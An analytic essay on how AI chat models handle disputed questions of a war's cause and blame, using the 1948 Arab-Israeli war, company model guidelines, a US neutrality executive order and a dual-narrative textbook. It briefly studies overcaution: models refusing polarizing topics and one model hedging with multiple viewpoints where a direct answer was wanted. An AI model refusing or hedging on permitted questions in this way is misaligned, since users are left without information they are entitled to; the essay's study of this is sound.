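# Where a Conflict Began: How AI Systems Should Answer Disputed Questions of Cause and Blame

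## How the choice of a first event assigns blame

People who argue over who started a war often agree about most of what happened but begin the story with different events. This matters because readers tend to see the first hostile act in an account as the offence and whatever follows as the reply. Historians, diplomats and schoolteachers have long dealt with this problem. It now also arises for large language models, the AI systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because users ask them how wars began and any answer that tells a story has to begin somewhere. A model could decline to pick a beginning, present each side's account, report what the evidence supports, or choose a beginning based on what the user wants explained.

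### One exchange, three stories

Suppose two neighbouring groups, A and B, take turns raiding each other, in the order A1, B1, A2, B2, A3. Three narrators have the same complete record, and none invents anything.

| Account begins at | What the narrator tells | Apparent aggressor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | A raided B. B struck back. A raided again, B struck back again, and A raided a third time. | A |
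| B1 | B raided A. A struck back. B raided again, and A struck back again. | B |
| A2 | A raided B. B struck back, and A raided again. | A, for a different raid |

The accounts that begin at A1 and A2 both make A the aggressor, but the first includes B1, which A could cite as provocation for A2. The second leaves B1 out, so A2 seems unprovoked. Every sentence in the table is true, so a fact-checker going sentence by sentence would pass all three accounts. The checker could object only if the narrator who began at B1 had called B's raid "unprovoked", since that word is a claim about what happened before the account begins.

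The example is simpler than any real quarrel. The raids are all alike, and A1 comes first only because the invented record starts there. If B had lost a cow in A1 and A had lost a thousand lives in B1, few people would think the order of the raids settled who was to blame. Which event comes first influences how people assign blame but doesn't determine it, and psychologists have run experiments on how large the influence is.

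Dividing a continuous exchange of acts into provocations and responses is called punctuation. Paul Watzlawick, Janet Beavin and Don Jackson popularized the term in *Pragmatics of Human Communication* (1967). They credited it to an earlier paper by Jackson and the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who had followed the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf. Bateson and Jackson observed that in a long exchange each act is both a response to the act before it and a stimulus to the one after. Experimenters avoid this difficulty by looking at very short stretches and deciding in advance that the stimulus comes from them. Bateson and Jackson challenged this approach with a joke about a laboratory rat that claims to have trained its experimenter to hand over food whenever it presses the lever.

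The best-known illustration, reproduced in Krimpedia's *Discrepant punctuation*, is a married couple in which the husband withdraws and the wife nags. If their acts are numbered in order, the wife sees groups of three that begin with his withdrawal (1-2-3, 3-4-5), and the husband sees groups that begin with her nagging (2-3-4, 4-5-6). Each places their own act in the middle and sees it as a mere reaction to the other's. The same passage applies the idea to arms races, in which every government sees its own weapons as defensive and its neighbour's as a threat.

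People cannot follow an exchange without punctuating it in this sense, so doing so is no fault. But the marriage example assumes that husband and wife each contribute half the trouble, and in a war the shares are part of what people dispute. Some quarrels also come from missing information, not just from the choice of a first event. In an example from Macmillan's *Organizing the Information You've Selected*, a chapter from a communication textbook, a student thinks a housemate burst in shouting for no reason. The housemate thinks he was ignoring her calls about a ringing phone, but he had headphones on. That quarrel may well fade once each learns what the other knew, whereas the three narrators of the raids already know everything and still tell different stories.

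### Two dates for the 1948 war

Britain had governed Palestine since the First World War, mostly under a League of Nations mandate. On 29 November 1947 the UN General Assembly voted to divide the country into a Jewish state and an Arab state. The next day Arab gunmen ambushed two buses and killed seven Jewish passengers, and fighting between the two communities spread. Israel declared its independence on 14 May 1948 as British rule ended, and on 15 May the armies of five Arab states entered the country.

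In *That's How It Happened*, the Israeli journalist Uri Avnery, who had fought in the war at 24, dated its start to the shooting at a Jewish bus. He was answering readers who accused the Zionists, the supporters of a Jewish state in Palestine, of starting the war to expel the Arabs. Other readers then insisted that it had begun on 15 May. Avnery (2017) replied in *How Did It Start?*, a column for the Israeli peace group Gush Shalom, that he had seen this many times: "Each side has its own date, proving that the other side started it."

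The two dates his readers were arguing about do not quite fit that description. Arabs act first in an account that starts on either date, and Israel and its supporters have used both.

An account that begins on 15 May presents the war as an attack by five established states on a new one, which suits a legal argument. In a speech excerpted in COJS's *May 17, 1948 American Delegate to U.N. on Invasion by Arab Armies*, the American delegate, Warren Austin, told the Security Council that the invading governments' own admissions were "the highest type of evidence of the international violation of law". But the date also creates a problem for Israel. In the Arab League's *Cablegram dated 15 May 1948 addressed to the Secretary-General* (1948), the Arab governments said that over a quarter of a million Arabs had already been driven from their homes. If the war began that day, those people left before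 it, and the invasion cannot explain their departure.

If the account begins with the bus, the departures took place during a war that Palestinian Arabs had started. Avnery writes that Arab villages commanded the roads, Jewish traffic came under fire, and removing the villages was the "inevitable strategy". But the earlier date weakens the case against the five states, because their armies then joined a war already more than five months old. The Arab League described their entry in much the same way, as an intervention to restore order in a country where two peoples were already killing each other. Israel's declaration of independence also implies the earlier start. In the text held by Refworld, the UN refugee agency's document archive, the founders appeal to Arab inhabitants "in the very midst of the onslaught launched against us now for months".

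The Arab governments chose neither date for their own case. Their cable begins with Palestine under Ottoman rule, moves to Britain's 1917 declaration in favour of a Jewish national home and Jewish immigration under the mandate, and reaches the partition vote only in the ninth of ten numbered points. It does not mention the ambush of the buses, referring instead to "disturbances" that the governments noted they had warned of.

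Avnery parodied this sort of regress in his column. His Jews and Arabs, with an occasional word from the British, answer each other with ever earlier dates, from the partition vote back through the Arab revolt of 1936, the riots of 1929 and the Balfour Declaration of 1917, until one side appeals to God and the other to Allah. He then considered beginnings of his own, first the founding ideas of Zionism and then a moment shortly before the First World War when the Zionist leader Max Nordau passed over an Arab offer of alliance against the Turks. He ended with the arrival of the first Jewish colonist in 1882, and described what followed as a clash between two national movements ignorant of each other. He evidently meant this beginning to blame neither side, but a Palestinian reader could still see the colonist's arrival as the offence.

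The regress also occurs on a smaller scale. In *The first wave*, the Israeli historian Benny Morris (2012) writes that the partition vote "triggered haphazard Arab attacks against Jewish traffic", beginning with the two buses. Elsewhere, however, he has judged it probable that the motive for the ambushes was robbery or revenge, with no direct link to the vote. An Arab had told the British about a training exercise held by Lehi, a Jewish underground group, and several Jews died when the British raided it. Lehi then killed five members of the Shubaki family, and the buses were attacked ten days later. Most analysts in the intelligence service of the Haganah, the main Jewish militia, thought the attackers wanted revenge for those killings, and an anonymous flyer posted in Jaffa supported this view. If they were right, the attack that opened the war was the fourth event in a sequence that began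 when the Arab informed the British.

A writer can treat each disputed starting date as the start of a separate war. Avnery (2015) called 1948 "not one war but two", the first between the Jews and Arabs of the country and the second between Israel and the neighbouring states. This division sorts out the chronology, because a writer can say that the bus attack began the first war and the armies' entry began the second, but it does not establish who was to blame for either.

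*Where does the clock begin?*, an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, compares two starting points for the hostility between Israel and Iran. In an account that starts with the Iranian revolution of 1979, Israel is defending itself against a regime that rejects its existence. In one that starts in 1948, Iran is joining a much older dispute, in which the grievance is the displacement of the Palestinians.

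### Four questions inside "who started it?"

Anyone who asks who started a war is asking at least four questions: what happened, what caused what, where the account should begin, and who is to blame.

What happened is a factual question. Seven passengers died on 30 November 1947 whatever one thinks of Zionism, and where the record is poor, better evidence would improve the answer. Causation is mostly a factual question too, but a harder one, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. The flyer in Jaffa, for example, is relevant to whether the gunmen would have attacked the buses if the UN had rejected partition. Evidence can also test claims about a whole period. Morris describes the months from December 1947 to March 1948 as a time of Arab initiative and Jewish defensiveness, with a growing number of Jewish reprisals. A reader can check that description against the record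 of attacks without first deciding which attack began the war, so people who cannot agree on a first event can still use evidence to settle many of their other disagreements.

Facts only partly settle where an account of a conflict should begin. They rule out an event that never happened or had no bearing on what followed, and they count against a starting point that hides something readers need to judge the rest. Several possible starting points usually remain, and the choice between them depends on the account's purpose.

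Blame depends on who did what and with what intention, but also on a moral or legal standard. Two people could agree on every event and every causal link and still disagree about whether partitioning a country against the wishes of its Arab majority wronged them, whether that wrong could excuse shooting bus passengers, or whether a state may send its army across a border to protect people on the other side. A judgment about blame also doesn't settle where the history should begin, since someone may condemn the ambush without reservation and still think that a history of the war should start in 1917.

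The starting point of a causal account of a conflict is the event or date at which it begins, and the account's window is the time from there to its last event. A background condition is a lasting state of affairs, such as an occupation, an alliance or an arms build-up, that made the event being explained more likely. A trigger is the short, datable act that came just before that event. The standard example is the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand at Sarajevo in 1914. HistoryNet's *Chain of Events* acknowledges that the First World War might well have broken out without the assassination, which implies that the background conditions were already dangerous.

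Causal selection means picking one or a few of an event's many causes to call "the cause", and philosophers disagree about what guides the choice. A narrator can make this selection without arguing for it, by choosing what period to cover. An account of 1948 that covers a few days can include the ambush but not thirty years of British rule, so the trigger becomes the cause by default. Covering a long period introduces a different bias. A history that begins under the Ottoman Empire can reduce seven killings to a symptom of wider conditions, as the Arab League's cable did, and obscure the role of the men who decided to shoot.

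### What differs when a model answers

There are three competing standards for how a model should handle a disputed question of cause and blame. Neutrality requires it not to favour a side or give its own verdict. Balance requires it to present the significant accounts fairly, each in its strongest form. Truthfulness requires it to say what the evidence supports, leave out nothing that would change the reader's understanding, and state its uncertainty.

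Neutrality, balance and truthfulness can call for different answers even over a single word. Avnery put the "invasion" of 15 May in quotation marks because the Arab armies had entered land that the UN had allotted to the Arab state, but he added that their declared aim was to crush the Jewish one. A model seeking a neutral verb might write that the armies "entered". A balanced answer would explain why one side says "invaded" and the other "intervened". A truthful answer would need to include both of Avnery's facts, whichever verb it used.

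Historians face these choices too, but their readers can more easily see and question them. Morris's chapter gives its period in the subtitle, "the Arab exodus, December 1947 – March 1948". Other historians can dispute his account, and a reader who distrusts the dates can consult another book. An AI model answers very many people, often in a single paragraph, with no preface to defend its starting point and no competing account alongside. If it habitually began the war on 15 May, all those people would get the same starting point, and few would notice that anyone had made a choice. If its habits differed between Hebrew and Arabic, two neighbours could each get a different first aggressor and believe they had consulted the same source.

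Unlike a reader of a printed page, a user in a conversation can ask what happened before the first event described, but this helps only users who suspect that something relevant happened earlier.

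## The view that a model should not choose a side's beginning

A company that doesn't want its model to give every user the same answer about who started a conflict may train the model to take no side. On this view, the model can describe the fighting and its outcome, but it should not adopt either side's starting point for the conflict or assign blame.

### The case for neutrality

If an AI company in San Francisco decided whether the 1948 war began with the ambush of two buses or with the entry of five armies, it would be ruling on the history of Israelis and Palestinians, who did not elect it and had no say. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gives a related reason for training its models to follow a fixed hierarchy of instructions. If the models obeyed only the instructions they judged good for society, the company writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI "would be in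 the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The passage is about obedience to instructions, but the same worry applies to assigning blame for a war.

Scale makes the worry more serious. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its Claude models. It argues that because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, and might lead to "a homogenization of views". It suggests that Claude imagine a thousand different users sending the same message and treat its reply as a policy for all of them. The thousand who ask who started the 1948 war might include a pupil in Haifa, a refugee's grandchild in Amman and someone in Ohio with no personal connection to the war.

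Another reason not to choose is to respect the user's own judgment. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that nobody can fully achieve neutrality, but they summarise the philosophical case for it, which is that neutrality respects people's freedom to decide for themselves and suits questions on which reasonable people disagree and the best view is hard to identify. They add that neutrality may be desirable in language models, as it is in universities, the news media and other fields that serve the public interest.

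These are better reasons for withholding a verdict than for withholding information. Someone who wants to make up their own mind about the bus ambush needs to know about the Shubaki killings ten days earlier, and a model that left them out to avoid controversy would make that person's judgment worse. Anthropic's concern about influence has a similar limit, since it does not stop Claude from calling some claims false. The argument about mandates also applies to silence, because nobody elected the company to keep quiet about blame either. Still, users who get no verdict can look for one elsewhere, which they may never do if the model gives them a wrong one.

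### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI publishes rules for its models' behavior in the Model Spec. The defaults in the first version, from 2024, included "Don't try to change anyone's mind", according to the company's announcement, *Introducing the Model Spec*. The October 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), has a narrower rule, under which the assistant must never steer users in pursuit of its own agenda but may argue for a side when a user asks. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a revision of August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters when a user asks why one side attacked "without provocation". The notes mention no change to the rules on agendas or objectivity.

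OpenAI treats factual and moral questions differently. On a factual question, the assistant should rely on evidence and emphasise the best-supported position. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally give context without taking a stance, although it should state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. "Who started the war?" is partly factual and partly moral. A model that followed both rules would presumably report the ambush as a fact and take no position on whether partition was unjust enough to excuse it.

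When a topic has several perspectives, OpenAI wants the assistant to describe the significant ones fairly, give the strongest arguments for each, and allocate attention according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". But an account that most of a country accepts may have little evidence behind it. Acceptance also depends on who is counted, since a survey of Hebrew readers would give a different result from a survey of Arabic readers. OpenAI also warns against "false neutrality", which means hedging when there is no valid opposing view. One of its examples is whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, a much easier question than how a war began.

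Anthropic rightly wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. By default, Claude should lean towards balanced information and, like most professionals who deal with the public, keep its political opinions to itself unless someone asks. It should use neutral terms rather than loaded ones where possible, be accurate and comprehensive on sensitive topics, and represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. The phrase "political spectrum" fits party politics better than a war between two peoples, in which two socialists on opposite sides may date the start of the conflict thirty years apart.

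Claude may decline to share an opinion, but Anthropic counts deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty, and calls them "epistemic cowardice". A model can therefore say that it would rather not judge who was to blame, but it can't be vague about who shot whom to keep that question from coming up.

Both companies let businesses that build on their models change these defaults. OpenAI gives the example of a service that a developer has instructed to argue against affirmative action, and notes that the service's users may not know about the instruction. A government might similarly build a history tutor that always begins its account of a conflict where the education ministry prefers. OpenAI has promised that in ChatGPT it will never use its own system messages, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, to intentionally compromise objectivity.

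### Neutrality as a condition of federal contracts

The United States government has made neutrality a condition of selling it language models. Under Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, agencies may buy only models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), the text of the order, opens with the concern that ideological biases or social agendas built into models can distort their outputs. Truth-seeking includes prioritising historical accuracy, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Neutrality means that developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, according to *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, an entry in AGORA's database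 of AI laws. Axios also quotes the order as saying that the government should hesitate to regulate models sold privately.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and purchasing, issued the implementing guidance on 11 December 2025. It requires vendors seeking contracts to measure and disclose their models' political bias, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their purchasing policies, the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. The guidance expires in December 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*. Hickok (2026), in the legal site Lawfare, objects that vendors may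 evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get little scrutiny. The guidance itself, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), leaves national security systems to other policies, so it may not affect many of the officials most likely to ask a model about a war.

The neutrality principle probably wouldn't rule out a slanted starting point even where it applies, because it covers only what developers encode intentionally. A model might usually begin its account of the 1948 war on 15 May because most of its training texts do. Such an account would also satisfy the demand for historical accuracy if every sentence in it were true.

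The order also calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" one of the most pervasive and destructive of the ideologies it is meant to keep out. A supporter could say that a rule against bias has to name the bias that prompted it. But the order complicates the argument that companies should stay out of these disputes because they lack a mandate, since a large customer may then decide what counts as neutral.

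### Four meanings of "neutral"

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the 1948 war in 100 words, and the model replies with exactly that many:

> On 29 November 1947 the United Nations voted to divide Palestine, then under British rule, into a Jewish state and an Arab state. The next day Arab gunmen ambushed two buses and killed seven Jewish passengers, and fighting spread between the two communities. Israel declared independence on 14 May 1948 as British rule ended, and the armies of five Arab states entered the country on 15 May. When the fighting stopped in 1949, Israel held more land than the UN plan had allotted to the Jewish state. About 700,000 Palestinians had lost their homes, and most of them never returned.

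If "neutral" means giving no verdict, the summary is neutral, because it includes nothing about who was to blame. But the first armed people it mentions are Arab gunmen.

It also does fairly well if "neutral" means using unloaded words. The attackers are "gunmen", not "terrorists", and the armies merely "entered". But "had lost their homes" is mild only because it omits whether people fled or soldiers expelled them, one of the main points in dispute. Anthropic's preference for neutral terms conflicts with its demand that answers be comprehensive. Since it asks for neutral terms only "where possible", the answer should probably include the missing fact.

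Neutrality can also mean applying the same procedure to all sides. The model might begin every summary of a war with the last major political decision before the fighting, as the summary above does, and a critic could check whether it did the same for India and Pakistan. A fixed procedure prevents favouritism in applying the rule, but the rule itself can still favour one side. If the rule were to begin with the first killing in the chain that led to the war, the summary above might have to open with Lehi's killing of five members of the Shubaki family. That rule would also disadvantage any side whose grievance was a law, a vote or a land sale.

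Fisher and colleagues define a version of this standard, which they call uniform neutrality, where a model gives much the same answer to a question regardless of what it knows about the user. They acknowledge that the answer may still be biased.

The most demanding meaning of neutrality is **having equal effects on all sides**. Testing the summary would require measuring how readers divided the blame before and after reading it. Readers in Haifa and Amman start from different beliefs, so a model aiming at equal effects might have to write them different summaries, which would violate uniform neutrality. It would also have to play down evidence that damaged one side more than the other. Fisher and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably assess neutrality of consequences, because outcomes are uncertain. They also argue that inaction favours the stronger side, citing work on how neutral states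 often help the stronger nation in a conflict. That argument is more convincing for arms embargoes than for a paragraph of history, where the advantage may go to whichever side has published more in the user's language.

### Why silence about blame is not enough

The main objection to the neutral view is that every summary has to begin with some event, even if the model removes the verdict and softens the words. A summary that begins with the UN vote leaves out the decades of British rule and Jewish immigration that fill most of the Arab League's cable. People who thought partition unjust also saw the vote itself as the offence, though it may look like a safe place to begin because it involved no violence.

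A model asked only for the warring parties and the number of dead can list them without writing a narrative. Most such lists also give the war's dates, though, and Avnery's readers were arguing about whether the war began in November 1947 or May 1948. The objection has less force against a list than against an explanation, but a user who asks how a war began wants an explanation.

Under OpenAI's rules, a model cannot avoid the problem by refusing to answer. OpenAI lists selective emphasis, omitting certain viewpoints and refusing to engage with controversial topics as forms of steering. It also calls refusing to discuss a polarizing event "itself a form of agenda", reasoning that refusal implicitly endorses the status quo narrative. In its example, a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. OpenAI rejects both a flat refusal and an answer that describes the square's monuments and the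 founding of the People's Republic in 1949 but omits the massacre of 1989. A model could give the second answer without saying anything false, just by choosing which years to cover.

OpenAI's reasoning fits Tiananmen better than it fits 1948. China's government censors discussion of the massacre, so a model's silence helps the government. If a model refused to discuss 1948, an Israeli and a Palestinian would probably each keep the account they grew up with. That is a poor result for anyone hoping to learn something, but it doesn't obviously favour one side.

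The companies also do not forbid selection itself. OpenAI's rule is against steering users in pursuit of the assistant's own agenda, and Anthropic counts selective emphasis as deception when Claude uses it to try to create a false impression. A model that has to pick a first event and does so in good faith breaks neither rule. An unexamined habit of selection is harder to classify because it can affect readers as a deliberate slant would, even though nobody intended it. The requirements of proportionate attention and comprehensiveness are more useful against such habits because a model can fail to meet them without any motive.

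### Neutrality by degrees

A defender of neutrality can accept that every account begins somewhere and still prefer a less partial one. Fisher and colleagues take this position, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality: four for a single answer, three for a system's overall behaviour and one for the whole market. The table applies them to the question of how the 1948 war began.

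| Technique | What would happen | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer. | The user learns nothing, and refusing one side's questions more often is a bias of its own. |
| Avoidance | The model answers a nearby question, such as when British rule ended. | The reply may confuse the user or carry a subtle slant. |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model reports all the reasonable starting points. | Someone has to decide which are reasonable, and the answer grows long. |
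| Output transparency | The model picks a starting point and labels the account as partial. | The account can still sway the reader. |
| Uniform neutrality | The model gives every user much the same account. | If the account is slanted, everyone gets the slant. |
| Reflective neutrality | The model begins where the user's own side begins. | Users hear what they already believe. |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known biases. | Users who know of a bias may still absorb it. |
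| Neutrality through diversity | Competing models begin in different places. | Users have to compare models and know how each one leans. |

Fisher and colleagues rate the techniques on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency, and none satisfies all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on user agency. That failure is a problem for the case for neutrality, because a model that told the whole world the war began on 15 May would be uniformly neutral but would also make people's opinions more alike. Reflective neutrality avoids this by giving Israelis and Palestinians separate accounts. A model can therefore become more neutral in one sense while becoming less neutral in another.

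The same researchers also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's R1 on political opinion questions, conspiracy theories and questions about universal rights. On the opinion questions, GPT-4o presented several reasonable viewpoints 99.3 percent of the time, while R1 took a side without labelling it in about 21 percent of its answers. On universal rights, the researchers wanted a direct reply, but Claude presented several viewpoints in 68.8 percent of its answers, which looks like the false neutrality OpenAI warns against.

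The experiment shows that models could already withhold a verdict on most policy questions, and that one of them did so too often. It is weaker evidence about how they would recount a war's history, because the questions centred on the United States and most called for opinions rather than histories. GPT-4o also labelled the answers, including its own, and in a small sample human checkers agreed with only 75 percent of its labels.

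The two techniques that rely on disclosure are the most promising of the eight for handling starting points. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" for each model, with separate versions for different countries and languages. The label could list the event that usually opens the model's account of each major war, in Hebrew and in Arabic.

A single answer can also carry a label. The model could add this sentence to its summary of 1948: "This summary begins with the UN vote; the Arab governments' own account began under the Ottoman Empire." That takes 17 of the 100 words, so the model would have to cut something else, perhaps the clause about Israel's extra land, and Palestinians might reasonably object to that cut. The label wouldn't cancel the influence of the chosen beginning, since Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that models can sway even users who know about the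 models' biases. But users who had no reason to suspect an earlier beginning would learn that one exists and could ask about it.

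## The view that a model should give each side's account

A model that summarizes 1948 can add a label noting that the story has another beginning. Under the standard of balance, it would tell that other story as well. The most developed version of this idea is a dual-narrative school textbook, which prints two sides' accounts of the same events next to each other without merging them. Israeli and Palestinian teachers wrote it for the Peace Research Institute in the Middle East (PRIME), which researchers from both peoples run together.

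### How the teachers wrote the book

Sami Adwan, a professor of education at Bethlehem University, and Dan Bar-On, a psychologist at Ben-Gurion University, started the project in 2002, in the middle of the second Palestinian uprising. With two historians, Adnan Musallam of Bethlehem and Eyal Naveh of Tel Aviv, they chose six Palestinian history and geography teachers and six Jewish Israeli history teachers. Bar-On and Adwan (2006), in *The PRIME Shared History Project*, describe four three-day workshops at a hotel in Jerusalem's Old City. They called off the workshops several times and often did not know until the last minute whether the Palestinians would get permits to enter the city.

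In March 2002 the teachers told each other about their lives, then split into three mixed groups. Each group listed the events that mattered to the conflict and picked one to write about: the Balfour Declaration of 1917, the 1948 war or the Palestinian uprising of 1987. In June they drafted the accounts, partly in the mixed groups and partly with only their own side. By August they had Hebrew and Arabic translations, and everyone read both accounts in their own language. They mostly asked for information, such as whether a translation was precise or why one event got so little space. The teachers then went home to correct their own texts and write a glossary for readers on the other side.

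The discussion gave neither team a veto over the other's account. The introduction to PRIME's first booklet, *Learning Each Other's Historical Narrative* (2003), describes the discussion's purpose as "not to criticize or to change the narratives". Bar-On and Adwan thought the teachers could accept an account so unlike their own because they felt their own was safe. The teams may have had more say over each other's wording later. *"Learning Each Other's Historical Narrative" in Israeli and Palestinian Schools*, by Adwan and Bar-On on the project's web page, lists "consensus agreement" on the final texts as one sign of success.

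On the printed page the two accounts run down either side, and pupils write their own comments in a blank column between them.

### Two accounts of 1948

The table compares the two accounts of the 1948 war in the English draft of the booklet. Deir Yassin was a village near Jerusalem where fighters from two underground groups, Lehi and the Irgun, killed many of its inhabitants in April 1948.

| | Israeli account | Palestinian account |
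|---|---|---|
| Name of the war | The War of Independence | The Catastrophe (*Nakba*) |
| First event | Violence in the early 1920s, in which Jews mostly defended themselves | The UN partition vote of 29 November 1947, followed by a return to the start of British rule |
| How the fighting began | Palestinian Arabs and Arab volunteers "attacked, and the war began" | "Fighting and clashes" began after the vote |
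| Jewish forces | The Haganah, mainly defensive at first | "Zionist gangs", better armed and trained than the Arab armies |
| Why Palestinians left | Their own fears, Jewish intimidation and some deportations, without high-level political orders | Expulsion, massacres and a deliberate campaign of terror |
| Refugees | No total | About 750,000 |
| Villages destroyed | About 370 | 418 |
| Killed at Deir Yassin | More than 250 | More than 100 |

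Neither the Israeli nor the Palestinian teachers mention the two buses. The Israeli teachers start their account early, which presents the war as the latest in a series of Arab attacks. The Palestinian teachers start with a vote and describe the first fighting without saying who attacked. They blame the defeat "first and foremost" on Britain, and then on Arab leaders.

The Israeli teachers, perhaps surprisingly, printed a higher death toll for Deir Yassin than the Palestinian teachers did. Historians now generally put the dead at between 100 and 120, close to the Palestinian teachers' figure.

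Bar-On and Adwan report that in the two sides' official schoolbooks, Israeli authors put the number of refugees at 600,000 to 700,000 and Palestinian authors at more than a million. The Palestinian teachers' figure of 750,000 is much closer to the Israeli range. It also roughly agrees with another passage in their account, where they write that 900,000 Palestinians had lived in what became Israel and 160,000 remained. The teachers may have been more careful because they were writing for classrooms on both sides, or they may have used better books. The Israeli teachers gave no total, so a pupil who read both accounts would not learn that the number had been disputed.

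Both teams cite the same book by Benny Morris on the origins of the refugee problem. The Israeli teachers use it to show that well-off Arabs left first, and the Palestinian teachers use it to show that a Jewish military order called for destroying most of the houses in the village of Zir'in. Both points can be true, which suggests that much of the difference between the accounts comes from which facts each team chose to include.

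Two selective accounts can both leave out the same important facts. The Israeli teachers describe the killing of 39 Jews at the Haifa oil refinery in December 1947 as the most serious of the Arab terror attacks. Shortly before it, members of the Irgun had thrown bombs at Arab workers outside the refinery gate, killing six. The Israeli teachers omit this, and the Palestinian teachers, who had reason to include it, do not cover the episode. A pupil who read both columns carefully would still think that no attack had preceded the refinery killings.

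### Why they did not write one story

The booklet's introduction calls a single joint narrative unrealistic "at this stage". Bar-On and Adwan thought one could emerge only after a culture of peace had replaced a culture of war, because people need time to mourn and to work through what happened to them. They accepted that a joint narrative might never become possible in this conflict. *Shared history project* (Adwan and Bar-On, 2004) also makes the political argument that a two-state solution requires textbooks with two narratives.

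French and German historians wrote a single shared account in their joint textbook, *Histoire/Geschichte*, which appeared in three volumes between 2006 and 2011 with the same content in both languages. A Franco-German youth parliament had proposed it in 2003, on the fortieth anniversary of the two countries' friendship treaty, and both governments took up the idea. By then France and Germany had been at peace for almost sixty years and had no territory in dispute. Their historians had also been comparing schoolbooks for decades. In 1951 a group of them agreed that the documents did not justify saying that any government or people had deliberately wanted a European war in 1914.

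Both countries could easily teach that sentence, but it didn't settle the question. Ten years later the German historian Fritz Fischer argued from the archives that Germany's leaders bore a large share of the responsibility for the war, and historians have debated it ever since. A merged account may record what both sides can accept, which is not always what the evidence best supports.

Much of PRIME's reasoning concerns what two peoples at war can bear to teach their children. *Shared narratives*, a text on Israeli-Palestinian peacemaking, goes further, holding that historical truth matters less for making peace than what the two societies believe happened. A mediator can work on that basis, but a user in Ohio who asks a model how the war began is not trying to make peace, and presumably wants to know what happened as well as what people believe. The case for giving that user two accounts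 must instead be that each side's beliefs are part of the explanation, and that a model that merged the accounts would have to decide by itself what to keep.

### How the two education ministries responded

The French and German governments backed their book, but Adwan and Bar-On kept theirs "under the radar" of both education authorities and hoped to have it ready for wider use after a peace agreement.

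The Israeli ministry's refusal is well documented. In September 2010 it told Sha'ar Hanegev high school, near Sderot, to stop using the complete textbook, published the year before, in an enrichment course for 15 pupils. According to a Haaretz report reposted in Right to Education's *Israeli Education Ministry bans textbook that offers Palestinian narrative* (2010), the ministry said that schools may use only approved books and that it had rejected this one five years earlier. It also summoned the principal. The only dispute is over the word "ban". *Difficult Times for a Visionary Project* (Croitoru, 2010) reports that the ministry called it nonsense to speak of banning a book it had never recognised.

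Reports conflict on how the Palestinian ministry responded to the book. The Jewish news agency JTA, citing Haaretz, reported that the ministry had approved it for two high schools near Jericho. On 12 October JMCC, reporting from Ramallah, attributed the same plan to the ministry itself. But The Forward's *Banned Textbook Offers a Lesson in Mideast Politics*, a later account of that October, reports that the ministry banned the book after learning that month that two of its schools were teaching it. The Forward's reporter could not get a comment from the ministry's spokesperson despite several attempts. The ministry may have approved the book and then changed its mind, but none of these reports establishes that.

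Few pupils saw the book, whatever the ministry decided. The Forward found almost the whole print run of 2,000 copies, half in Hebrew and half in Arabic, in a warehouse in Beit Jala. The New Press published an English edition, *Side by Side*, in 2012.

### From a textbook to a model

To apply PRIME's method, a model would first have to decide who counts as a side. PRIME recognised two, and gave no column to Britain, which the Palestinian teachers blame most, or to the Arab governments that sent armies in May 1948. The right list probably depends on the question. If a user asks why five armies entered the country on 15 May, the governments that sent them are a side, and their cable to the UN gives their account. Britain is a side if the user asks why the British left. A reasonable rule would be to include any party whose actions the answer explains or judges, and the groups that suffered most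 from those actions.

The model would then need someone to speak for each side. *Shared History Booklet Project*, an earlier report on the project by Adwan and Bar-On, argues that children should learn the other side's narrative as that side presents it. But the project's twelve teachers couldn't represent two peoples. The first Palestinian team came from Hebron, Bethlehem and East Jerusalem, and had nobody from Gaza or the refugee camps of Lebanon. The Israeli team was entirely Jewish, and neither team included an Arab citizen of Israel.

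A model is in a worse position because it writes both accounts itself, from whatever its training texts contain, and no Israeli or Palestinian colleague reads the draft before the user does. It can partly make up for this by relying on documents each side produced and naming them. Official documents are the easiest to find, but they give the views of governments. The Arab League's cable is an account by neighbouring states, and a Palestinian villager of 1948 might have given a quite different one.

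Each side also includes people who disagree with it. Adwan and Bar-On suggested that the book might one day contain four narratives, two Israeli and two Palestinian, because neither community has a single view of its history. The columns already included some dissent. The Palestinian teachers printed a cartoon mocking Arab leaders who celebrate a medieval victory while Israel takes the land. The Israeli teachers quoted Natan Yellin-Mor, a former Lehi leader, asking who had told the killers at Deir Yassin to be proud of what they had done. Uri Avnery, who described a clash of two national movements, would not fit comfortably in either column, although the Palestinian teachers cite one of his books secondhand.

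Four full accounts would be a tiresome answer to a short question. A model could give two and add a sentence on where each side is divided, for example that Israeli historians disagree about how far commanders planned the expulsions. It should give a dissenting view its own account when the user asks about the point that divides that side.

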